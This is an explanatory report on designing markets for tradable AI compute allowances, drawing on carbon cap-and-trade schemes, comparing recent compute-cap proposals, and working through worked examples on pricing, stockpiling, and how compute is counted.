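# Tradable compute allowances: market design and the detection of stockpiling

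## How an allowance market works

A tradable compute allowance would be a permit to use a fixed amount of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). A regulator would issue a limited number of these permits, and a company that held more than it needed could sell the rest. Researchers have sketched a few versions of this market. One proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), would give companies yearly allowances for running AI models. No such market exists, so evidence on how companies would behave in one has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from markets in permits to emit carbon dioxide.

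Those markets use a system called cap and trade. The regulator sets a cap, the total number of allowances for a period. Each company under the scheme must then surrender, or hand in, one allowance for every unit it has emitted. A company with that duty, together with its affiliates, is called a compliance entity. Companies buy and sell allowances, and this trading, rather than the regulator, determines how much each one emits.

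Two carbon markets matter most here. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a joint scheme of eastern US states that started in 2009 and covers fossil-fuel power plants of 25 megawatts or more. It has had eleven member states since Virginia rejoined in July 2026. ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets, counted 222 facilities under RGGI's rules in 2024. The European Union's Emissions Trading System is far larger, with more than 10,000 installations. According to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a yearly review by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, authorities gave away 492 million allowances in 2025 and auctioned another 589 million, and the price averaged €74 per tonne.

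RGGI relies much more on selling. Auctions account for 94 percent of all allowances it has put into circulation, according to Potomac Economics' *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025). Potomac Economics is the market monitor, an outside firm that RGGI hires to examine bids, holdings and trades for manipulation. This report covers RGGI at greater length than its size would suggest because the monitor's reports are unusually detailed about who holds allowances and why.

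### One allowance from issue to surrender

Each allowance that the RGGI states sold at their auction of 3 December 2025 was an entry in an electronic registry, had its own serial number, and covered one short ton (2,000 pounds) of carbon dioxide. Under RGGI's *Model Rule* (2025), the template from which each state writes its regulations, the serial number also shows the allowance's allocation year. Traders call this the vintage, the year from which an allowance is valid. Vintages let a regulator sell allowances in advance without letting companies use them before their vintage year. Massachusetts, which runs its own carbon scheme alongside RGGI, did this in December 2025, when it offered 2026 and 2027 allowances at the same auction (Potomac Economics, 2025).

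Allowances first go on sale at auction, which is called the primary market. Anyone may take part. RGGI's *CO2 Allowance Auctions Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists individuals, brokers and environmental organizations among the eligible bidders, though a purchase limit restricts how much each can buy. RGGI's December auction cleared at $26.73 per allowance.

RGGI's *Preparing for CO2 Budget Source 2025 Interim Control Period Compliance* (2025) sets out the fixed timetable for a power company that bought the allowance for its own use. The company had to report its last emissions of 2025 by 30 January 2026. It then had until 11:59 p.m. on 2 March to have enough allowances in its compliance account, a registry account for meeting the obligations of a particular plant. The states deducted the allowances it owed on 3 March. Deduction is permanent, so each allowance can cover only one ton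 of emissions.

That deadline applied to only half of the year's emissions. RGGI works in three-year control periods. After each of the first two years, a company surrenders allowances for 50 percent of that year's emissions, and after the third year it surrenders all it still owes for the period. The current control period ends on 31 December 2026, and full settlement is due at the start of March 2027.

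This delay matters for detecting a stockpile because companies hold many allowances that they already owe. At the end of 2025, 175 million RGGI allowances were in circulation, about two years' supply. Companies still owed about 127 million of these, about 41 million for 2024 and about 86 million for 2025. That left a surplus of 48 million, the figure Potomac Economics gives for what it calls the private bank of surplus allowances.

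A company that comes up short must surrender three allowances in later periods for each ton it failed to cover, and IETA (2025), a business association for emissions trading, notes that each state adds other penalties. *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026) reports a September 2026 auction price of $37.65, at which a missing ton would cost about $113 instead of $38. Because the company pays in allowances, the penalty rises with their price. If paying a fixed cash fine cancels the debt instead, no company will pay more than the fine for an allowance, and emissions can exceed the cap once the price reaches that level. A compute regulator would have to choose carefully between these penalties, because a developer close to releasing a valuable model might treat even a steep fine as a business expense.

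The holder of the December allowance could also have kept it for a later period, which is called banking. RGGI permits banking, and the Maryland Department of the Environment confirms that banked allowances will remain valid for compliance under the new rules that start in 2027. Banking helps protect companies against a bad year, and it can also be profitable. The auction price fell to $24.99 in March 2026, but rose to $35 in June (RGGI, 2026) and $37.65 in September, so an allowance bought in December had gained 41 percent by then.

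A bank that is too large weakens the cap, however, because companies can emit more than the year's new supply of allowances. RGGI had a surplus of 140 million allowances at the end of 2013. The states have responded with three rounds of cuts to the number of new allowances they sell, and the last round lowered the 2025 cap from 81.3 million tons to 66.6 million. When an auction price passes a set trigger, the states sell extra allowances from a reserve, as they did with 8.1 million in March 2025. Not counting any adjustment for Virginia's return, the cap falls from 69.8 million tons in 2027 to 9.0 million in 2037, which gives companies a reason to bank allowances now.

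### Resale and futures

After the first sale, allowances trade in the secondary market. RGGI holds auctions only once every three months, and a power company that needs more allowances after a hot July may not want to wait until September. It can buy them from another holder. RGGI recognizes the buyer as the owner only after the seller records the transfer in the registry.

Many trades involve no immediate transfer of allowances. In a futures contract, two parties agree today on a price for allowances to be delivered in a particular future month. One standard RGGI contract covers 1,000 allowances. Potomac Economics' *Report on the Secondary Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2026) gives an example in which a firm buys one contract at $3.50 per allowance and deposits $3,500 with the exchange, or whatever fraction the exchange demands. The futures price then drops to $3. The exchange moves $500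 from the buyer's account to the seller's, and the buyer now needs only $3,000 on deposit. If the price is still $3 at delivery, the buyer pays $3,000 for the allowances. Including the $500 it has already lost, it has paid $3,500, the price it agreed to at the start. If the price had risen instead, the exchange would have moved money from the seller to the buyer, and the buyer's total would still have been $3,500.

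A call option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy at a stated price. An owner with a stated price of $4 will buy when the market price is $5 on the expiry date, and will let the option lapse when it is below $4.

Allowances trade much more heavily through futures than through direct transfers. In the first quarter of 2026, unaffiliated firms transferred 29 million RGGI allowances between them, while futures trades covered 168 million. In the EU, futures make up nearly three quarters of trading on exchanges, and ESMA regards them as a main route by which allowances pass from financial firms to the companies that must surrender them. The registry therefore does not fully show who could control supply, because a firm with a large futures position may have almost no allowances in its account until the delivery month.

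### What compute is

Compute is the processing power that AI models need and the hardware that provides it. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Some proposals would cap the number of operations directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would count their own operations and stop at a limit.

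People in the industry more often buy compute by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Turning one measure into the other takes four numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × the chip's top speed in FLOP per second × the share of that speed actually reached

Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, has a top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number formats usual for AI work. An hour at that speed is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, though real jobs achieve much less. Because chips differ widely, analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

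Developers use compute mainly for training, research experiments and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data, usually in long runs planned well ahead. Research experiments are the many smaller runs in which staff, and increasingly AI agents, try out ideas. Inference is running a finished model for users. A single answer takes very little compute, but the total depends on customer demand, which the developer does not control. A power company forecasting its emissions faces a similar problem, but it has no real counterpart to a research team that suddenly finds a promising idea and wants ten times as many chips next month.

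A market in compute itself already exists and is easy to confuse with a market in allowances. Companies rent chips by the hour, and exchanges want to sell futures on the rental price. In August, the derivatives exchange CME Group (2026) announced two such contracts, one for Nvidia's H100 chip and one for its newer B200. Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that CME did not get approval in time for its planned October launch. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, was still considering the matter at the end of October, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. A rival exchange, Kalshi, already had a similar product by August, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*.

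None of these contracts gives anyone permission to compute. Under a cap, a developer would need both the chip and an allowance. If the rules permit banking, allowances would be easier to hoard than chip time, because a developer could save unused allowances for the next year, while unused chip time is lost.

### An invented market

No real market in compute allowances exists, so the arithmetic here uses a hypothetical one. Its regulator issues 1,000 allowances a year, and five AI developers and one investment fund take part.

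| Firm | Type | Allowances it expects to need in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | 350 |
| B | Developer | 250 |
| C | Developer | 200 |
| D | Developer | 120 |
| E | Developer | 80 |
| F | Fund | 0 |

The needs add up to exactly 1,000, so this market has no slack. If F buys 50 allowances and holds them unused, the developers will be 50 short in total, however they trade. RGGI had much more slack at the end of 2025, when its surplus of 48 million allowances was over half of a year's emissions. A new compute scheme would start with no banked allowances.

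Letting firms trade can reduce the total cost of a shortage. Suppose that one year the regulator issues only 960 allowances. A, D and E get what they need, while B and C each get 20 fewer than they need, which leaves B with 230 and C with 180. B can make its models more efficient to run, which costs $1 million for each missing allowance. C is in the middle of a training run, and each missing allowance costs it $4 million. Without trade, B loses $20 million and C loses $80 million, for a total of $100 million.

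If C buys 20 allowances from B at $2.5 million each, it pays $50 million and avoids a loss of $80 million. B must then do without 40 allowances, which costs it $40 million, but it receives $50 million, for a net gain of $10 million. Each firm is $30 million better off than it was without trade. The payment only moves money from one firm to the other, so the real cost of the cut falls from $100 million to $40 million, and the two firms still use 410 allowances in total.

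In practice, each allowance a firm gives up would cost it more than the last, because firms make the cheapest cuts first. If giving up its *x*th allowance costs B 0.1*x* million dollars, and giving up its *y*th costs C 0.3*y* million, then equal cuts of 20 cost about $20 million for B and $60 million for C. C buys allowances from B as long as the next one is worth more to C than to B, so trade stops where 0.1*x* = 0.3*y*. Since *x* + *y* must be 40, B gives up 30 and C gives up 10. One more allowance is then worth $3 million to either firm, and this becomes the market price. The total cost falls from $80 million to $60 million, the lowest possible for a combined cut of 40, though the saving is smaller than with flat costs.

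This argument is strong for carbon, since a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. It is harder to make for compute, because a regulator whose main worry is one enormous training run cares very much who ends up with the allowances, and free trade could move them to the developer it worries about most.

B might also refuse to sell, because B and C are rivals and B may gain customers if C has to abandon its training run. In the flat-cost example, C will pay at most $80 million for the 20 allowances, and giving them up costs B $20 million. If B expects to gain more than $60 million from C's failure, no price suits both, and B keeps allowances that C needs more than B does.

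## Proposals for compute quotas and allowances

Most plans for limiting AI compute would give each company or country an allowance that it could not sell. Three recent proposals would allow trade, and each would cap something different. *AI Cap-and-Trade* would cap inference but not training. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* would cap the largest training runs. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario for an international agreement, would cap the number of chips.

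### Schemes that allow trade

Tomei and colleagues argued in 2025 for research into market-based AI governance, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* applies the idea to efficiency. Each year, a governing body would give every company that uses more than a set number of FLOP free allowances for running models for consumers. Companies could bank or sell unused allowances, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding their allowances. The goals are to save energy and to help small firms, since an efficient startup could sell its spare allowances to a wasteful larger rival. The allowances are free because companies might otherwise move abroad, a problem the paper calls AI leakage.

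Training is exempt because a cap on all AI computing might damage research. The paper estimates that inference is large enough to be worth capping on its own. At 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per query and 2.5 billion queries a day, OpenAI would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, nearly as much as it takes to train a leading model. But developers also use a lot of compute for experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which an AI company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent for research that makes its models more capable. A cap on consumer inference would not cover most of that company's computing.

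Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, is more concerned with safety. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of a model's abilities to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute for those runs in each period and auction the allowances. A developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer allowances for the same run, so the most dangerous developer would pay more for each unit of compute. This partly answers the worry that free trade would move allowances to that developer, though it could still buy them if it had enough money. Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audit and testing capacity in countries that lack it. The article gives no figure for the cap, and Christoph concedes that developers might split a large run to stay under the threshold.

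*Plan A* is a scenario on a much larger scale, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and companies publish all their AI research. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the part of the plan on trade. Member countries limit growth in their total production of chips and robots to fourfold a year. By 2032 the US cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and permission to own one robot costs about $200,000.

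Governments would sell these allowances to the highest bidder and let holders trade them freely, according to the description of the plan by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. The money would pay for a citizens' dividend, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast on *Plan A*. The plan also keeps cap and trade in reserve for consumer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says this might become necessary if production of those chips were heading for about twice its current level.

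The countries would have to divide the cap among themselves before any company could trade. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this to be the hardest part of negotiating limits on robots. Equal limits per person would shrink China's lead, and the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The review finds no obvious compromise and suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement.

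### Limits without trade

A simpler proposal is a draft treaty for a global compute cap. Countries that signed it would ban any AI system whose development takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP. Despite the name, the treaty limits the compute used for each system, not the total. A company could train a hundred models just below the ceiling, and a company that trained none would have no unused allowance to sell. Leading models take roughly a thousand times more compute to train than the ceiling allows.

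In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed another plan. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, in effect setting the quota for new training chips at zero. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the researchers.

Other proposals from 2026 would limit how a company divides up its compute. In July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace" AI development, or deliberately slow it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four options:

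- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers (for example, 70 percent) and for safety work with published results (for example, 25 percent);
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a limit on the risk that a company may create, as judged by outside assessors.

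The minimum shares would leave 5 percent of a company's compute for everything else, including private research on more capable models. Three months later, Larsen and Dean proposed capping that research directly, at 15 percent of each company's compute. They estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use that time to prepare a more lasting agreement such as *Plan A*.

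A percentage cap lets a company do more capabilities research as it acquires more chips. Under a 15% cap, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could use 15,000 for this research, and if it doubled its fleet it could use 30,000. Such a cap is easier to introduce than a fixed limit because nobody has to decide how much research the whole industry may do, but total research can still grow as fast as companies can buy chips.

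The cap could be made tradable, though neither proposal describes a market. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips uses only 10,000 for capabilities research and sells a rival with 50,000 chips its allowance for the other 5,000. The rival may then use 12,500, or 25 percent of its fleet. Together the two firms still use 15 percent of their chips, and both may be better off. But the trade would let a company that was close to a dangerous capability speed up, which is what the cap is meant to prevent.

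Chip export controls are the closest any government has come to compute quotas. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies faced no national limit, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost no advanced chips. Most other countries each had a quota through 2027 equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. In May 2025, just before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. In March 2026 the press reported on draft export rules with new tiers.

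Countries could not sell these quotas. If companies in India had wanted only half of India's quota, companies in Brazil could not have bought the rest. The department would normally have approved orders until a country reached its limit, so buyers would have had good reason to order chips before they needed them. A quota that cannot be sold can therefore encourage stockpiling too.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* cites earlier US export controls as evidence that scarcity makes developers more efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips but matched leading models at a fraction of their cost. This is suggestive, but companies also have reasons to save compute even when no cap applies. The same paper reports that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold without one. DeepSeek's success is a warning for a regulator worried about dangerous models, because it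 means the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model each year.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who gets the quota | Trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Yearly inference for consumers | Large AI companies, for free | Yes |
| Christoph | Total compute for high-stakes training | Developers, by auction | Yes |
| *Plan A* | Chips and robots | Countries, which sell allowances | Yes |
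| Draft treaty | Compute for any one system | Nobody; one ceiling applies to all | No |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capabilities research | Each AI company | No |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Chips sent to a country | Countries | No |

### How a price on compute changes a company's choices

*AI Cap-and-Trade* includes a small mathematical model of a company choosing how much inference to run. More compute lowers the error of its answers, but each extra unit helps less than the last. If *x* is the amount of compute, the model takes the error to be *x*⁻ᵏ, where a larger *k* means that error falls faster. Each unit costs *a* for electricity and other running costs. The company chooses *x* to maximize

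−*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax*

It stops adding compute when the next unit reduces the error by exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

*x*\* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, the company uses 10 units. (The units are arbitrary.)

Now suppose that the company needs an allowance for each unit and can buy or sell allowances at a price *b*. Using one costs *b* even if the company received it for free, because the company could have sold it instead. A unit of compute therefore costs *a* + *b* in total, and the best choice becomes

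*x*\* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

If *b* is also 0.01, use falls from 10 units to 7.07.

Any charge on compute would produce this reduction, which the paper presents as a proven benefit of cap and trade. The formula does not include the number of free allowances, so a company with 20 allowances and a company with none would both use 7.07 units, though the first would be richer. Because the model takes *b* as given, the result describes a tax of 0.01 per unit combined with a gift to each company.

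In a real market, the cap determines the price. If all companies are identical and the regulator issues 5 allowances to each, the price rises until each company wants to use exactly 5. With *k* = 1, that means 1/(*a* + *b*) = 25, so *a* + *b* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.03. If the regulator issued 10 to each, companies would have all they wanted and the price would be zero.

The paper claims that cap and trade can leave a company better off. Without a cap, the company's score is −0.2, made up of 0.1 in error and 0.1 in running costs. With 10 free allowances and a price of 0.01, it uses 7.07, sells 2.93, and improves its score to about −0.18. But it needs a buyer, and if its rivals are identical and also have 10 allowances each, they all want to sell and the price collapses. With a tighter cap of 5 each, nobody trades and every company's score falls to −0.25. Some companies can gain, but only at the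 expense of others, so the benefit to society has to come from things the model leaves out, such as lower emissions.

Companies start to trade once they differ. Suppose two companies each receive 4.5 allowances, and one has running costs of 0.01 per unit while the other has costs of 0.0325. At a price of 0.03, the first wants 5 units and the second wants 4, so the second sells half an allowance to the first. The company with the *lower* costs is the buyer because its lower costs make it want more computing. The paper predicts that efficient companies will be the sellers. It measures allowances in units of power, so an efficient company gets more FLOP from each one and needs fewer for the same amount of computing. Which effect is larger would depend on how much extra computing a company does when its costs fall.

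The model also shows how unstable the price could be. If a new product makes accurate answers four times as valuable to every company, the cap of 5 still holds, but the price rises from 0.03 to 0.15. A company that foresaw the product could make a large profit by buying allowances early, even if it never used them. The model leaves out this kind of early buying because it covers a single year. It also assumes that no company is big enough to affect the price.

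### A tax instead of a cap

If a regulator knew exactly how much companies valued compute, a tax and a cap could give the same result. In the example with identical companies, a tax of 0.03 leads each to use 5 units, just as the cap does. In practice the regulator has to guess. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two policies under this uncertainty. A wrong guess changes how much companies use under a tax and the price they pay under a cap.

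Suppose the regulator in the invented market with 1,000 allowances believes that the thousandth unit of compute is worth $3 million to developers and does $3 million of harm to everyone else. It expects the same outcome from a cap of 1,000 units as from a tax of $3 million per unit. Each further unit is worth $10,000 less to developers than the one before it. Then a research advance makes every unit worth $1 million more. Under the cap, use stays at 1,000 units and the price rises to $4 million, while under the tax, developers use another 100 units, until the last one is again worth $3 million.

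Those 100 units are worth about $350 million to developers. If each still does $3 million of harm, the total harm is $300 million, and the tax gives a better result than the cap by $50 million. But if the harm rises by $40,000 with each unit, the 100 units do about $500 million of harm, and the cap is better by $150 million. In Weitzman's formula, the expected advantage of the tax is

σ²(*c* − *d*) / 2*c*²

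Here *c* is how fast the value to developers falls with each unit, *d* is how fast the harm rises, and σ² measures the uncertainty in the regulator's estimate of that value. The tax is better when *c* is larger than *d*, and the cap is better when *d* is larger.

For the goals of *AI Cap-and-Trade*, this argument favors a tax. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so a little more inference in one year hardly changes the harm from the next ton. A cap makes more sense if danger rises sharply once companies use more than a certain amount of compute, but nobody has measured how steeply it rises. The danger may also depend on the size of a single training run, which a cap on the industry's total would not control. The draft treaty's ceiling, though blunt, is aimed at that problem.

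A regulator can also combine a cap with a tax. The states in RGGI already do this to a limited extent by selling extra allowances from a reserve at a trigger price. If a compute regulator offered unlimited extra allowances at a fixed price, its cap would work like a tax whenever demand was high.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax instead of tradable allowances. The tax is a surcharge on inference that applies where the customer buys it. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process.) A company could not escape the tax by moving its data centers abroad, the threat that led *AI Cap-and-Trade* to propose free allowances. But a tax on sales would not cover training or a company's internal experiments.

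Growiec and colleagues doubt that a token tax would raise much money in the long run. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, hardware will be the scarce resource and most income will go to the owners of chips and robots. They compare *Plan A*'s allowances to a tax on capital, which they think would do more to reduce inequality. The comparison holds only if governments sell the allowances, because free allocation leaves their value with the companies. In the invented market, auctioning 1,000 allowances at $3 million each would raise $3 billion a year for the public.

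### Would a cap protect the leading companies?

Critics of free allocation argue that a compute cap could raise companies' profits as a cartel does, by restricting output, but with the government's help. If less compute means fewer AI services for sale, their price may rise, and companies with free allowances would keep the extra income. New companies would have to buy allowances from their established rivals.

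*AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that its scheme would help small companies because they could earn money by selling spare allowances. That income may help a startup survive, but a startup that succeeded would soon need to buy allowances. Auctions better answer the complaint about free income, since leading companies would have to pay for their allowances too, though they could still outbid everyone else. *Plan A* would instead require companies to publish their AI research, so that dozens of firms around the world could catch up with the leaders.

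The legal objection is that private agreements to slow AI development could violate antitrust law. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the development of frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which would create serious risks under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. An existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection, so the firm recommends government involvement and possibly a new exemption. A private scheme with tradable quotas might look especially bad because cartels often assign quotas to their members.

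Supporters of coordination reply that a company that slowed down alone would fall too far behind. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that a company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. This is a good argument for common rules, but it does not show that the companies should write them.

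A cap set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeyed it would not be making a deal with its rivals. Trading allowances could bring some of it back. A developer that asks another for 50 more allowances reveals something about the size of its next project, and regular talks about allowances could become talks about who will build what. Anonymous auctions and exchanges would reduce this risk, though with five developers in the market, others might easily guess who was buying.

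The rules could also help the largest companies in less direct ways. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn against regulation that concentrates power in a few companies or puts more cautious developers at a disadvantage. A compute market could do both if it gave more allowances to developers that had used more compute in the past. A developer that had held back for safety reasons would then receive fewer than one that had expanded as fast as it could.

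## What one allowance would permit

*AI Cap-and-Trade* would measure allowances in power, Christoph in training compute, and *Plan A* in chips. The unit affects how much computing a cap allows, because a company can do more with the same electricity if it buys more efficient chips, and more with the same chips if it improves its software.

### Four ways to count compute

The most direct unit is the operation, but an operation is not a fixed amount of work. A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision but lets the chip perform more operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reports that President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, counted any floating-point operation, regardless of how many bits each number used. Operations are also hard for outsiders to count. Without the developer's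 records, they have to start from the number of chips and hours and estimate what share of their top speed the chips reached.

Chip-hours are easier to check because cloud providers already track them for each customer. The regulator would convert hours on different chips into H100-equivalents. An hour counts the same whether the chip is working near its limit or mostly waiting for data, so a developer with better software needs fewer allowances for the same job. The regulator would also have to decide whether a company needs allowances for chips it has reserved but is not using.

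Installed capacity is the number of H100-equivalents that a company owns or rents. A regulator could work it out from sales records and visits to data centers without seeing what the chips are running. US export law already uses a limit of this kind. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires a license to supply chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A regulator would need its own register of chips, because public data would not be accurate enough to enforce a cap. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates worldwide sales with an uncertainty range whose top is usually about twice its bottom.

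Electricity is the easiest to measure, since every data center has a meter, but a cap on electricity allows more computing as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold each year. The regulator must also choose where to put the meter, because a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips.

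Whatever the unit, a cap has to assign compute to particular companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but this probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could add up to 25 percent. A cap would need a rule on which of the two companies surrenders allowances for those chips.

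Suppose a company keeps the same H100s for a year and changes one thing about how it runs them. Its count would change as follows:

| Unit | Switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | Raises utilization from 40 to 50 percent of top speed | Leaves a tenth of its chips idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | Doubles | Rises by a quarter | Falls by a tenth |
| Chip-hours used | No change | No change | Falls by a tenth |
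| Installed capacity | No change | No change | No change |
| Electricity | Little change | Rises slightly | Falls by less than a tenth |

Chip-hours look like the best unit for a cap on particular activities, since a company can assign each hour to a training run or a customer. Installed capacity suits a cap on all of a company's computing, and measuring it depends least on the company's own records.

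### Converting between two chips

Both of these units need an exchange rate between chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. Nvidia's published specifications make it possible to do this for its new Rubin chip, though the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Without sparsity the H100's speed is half as high, as the University of Tübingen notes in its guide to the chip. Nvidia gives Rubin's 8-bit speed without sparsity, as 17,500 trillion. The correct ratio is therefore

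17,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 8.8

Anyone who used the H100's headline figure would get 4.4. The ratio also depends on the number format:

| Number format | H100 (trillion operations per second) | Rubin (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents per Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit | None listed; 1,979 in 8-bit | 35,000 | 17.7 |

Epoch AI says the choice of number format usually makes little difference, because halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's speed. That holds for the H100 but not for Rubin, which is more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Japan's planned national AI data center, with 27,500 Rubin chips, would count as about 111,000 H100s in 16-bit and 243,000 in 8-bit.

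A change in the conversion rate could create a surplus by accident. Suppose developer B in the invented market uses only Rubin chips and needs 250 of the 1,000 allowances at the 8-bit rate. If the regulator switches to the 16-bit rate after B has bought them, B needs only 114, and the other 136 look like a stockpile.

Mistakes in the starting figures matter just as much. *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives the H100's maximum 16-bit speed as 133.8 trillion operations per second, less than a seventh of the speed Nvidia lists without sparsity. A regulator that used the lower number would greatly overestimate how many chips a company needs.

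Even a correct rate compares only top speeds, while real jobs also depend on memory and the connections between chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that Nvidia's GB300 system, the generation before Rubin, delivered up to 65 times the H100's inference performance when both used 8-bit numbers. The average gain is also large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A cap in H100-equivalents would therefore restrict AI services less each year, even if the number of allowances stayed the same.

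The computing power allowed under an electricity cap would also grow as chips became more efficient. By Nvidia's figures, a megawatt can power a data center with 400 Rubin chips, which match about 3,500 H100s at 8-bit precision. The same megawatt would run only about 700 H100s, assuming the site draws twice the chips' rated 700 watts. No conversion rate will be right for every job, so a regulator would do better to publish one rate for each chip and keep it fixed until the end of a control period.

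### Which computing would need an allowance

A cap on all AI compute is the simplest to enforce because nobody has to sort one kind of work from another. But a company would need the same allowances to test a model for safety, or to answer a customer's question, as to train a more dangerous model.

A cap on large training runs is more selective. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute suits regulation because developers can estimate it before a run, outsiders can verify it, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Biden's order used 10²⁶. Both used the threshold to decide which models needed closer scrutiny. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds for that purpose but say they are an imprecise measure of risk. A market would rely more heavily on the compute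 figure, because that figure would determine how much each developer pays.

Training runs also account for less of AI progress than they once did. When the EU drafted its law, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages now matter much more, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48 percent. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

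Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that delaying training runs while research continues leads to a "software overhang," in which companies accumulate better methods they have not yet used and progress jumps once they may train again. Under a cap on large runs, the same jump could happen whenever a developer collected enough allowances for one.

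A threshold also gives developers a reason to split training into smaller runs. Suppose that runs above 10²⁶ FLOP need one allowance for every 10²⁴ FLOP, at $3 million each. A run just over the threshold needs about $300 million in allowances, while a run just under it needs none. A developer with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training to do would pay $900 million for allowances if it did one run and nothing if it did four equal ones. The regulator could charge only for compute above the threshold to remove the sudden jump, but the single run would still need $600 million in allowances and the four smaller runs would still need none.

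Splitting compute among four weak models does not produce the equivalent of one strong model, but developers already spread the work behind one model over several others. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Other models write training data or grade answers. Regulators could count all the compute that contributes to a model, and the EU already counts the generation of synthetic training data. They could also apply the threshold to a company and its affiliates instead of to each run, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* does.

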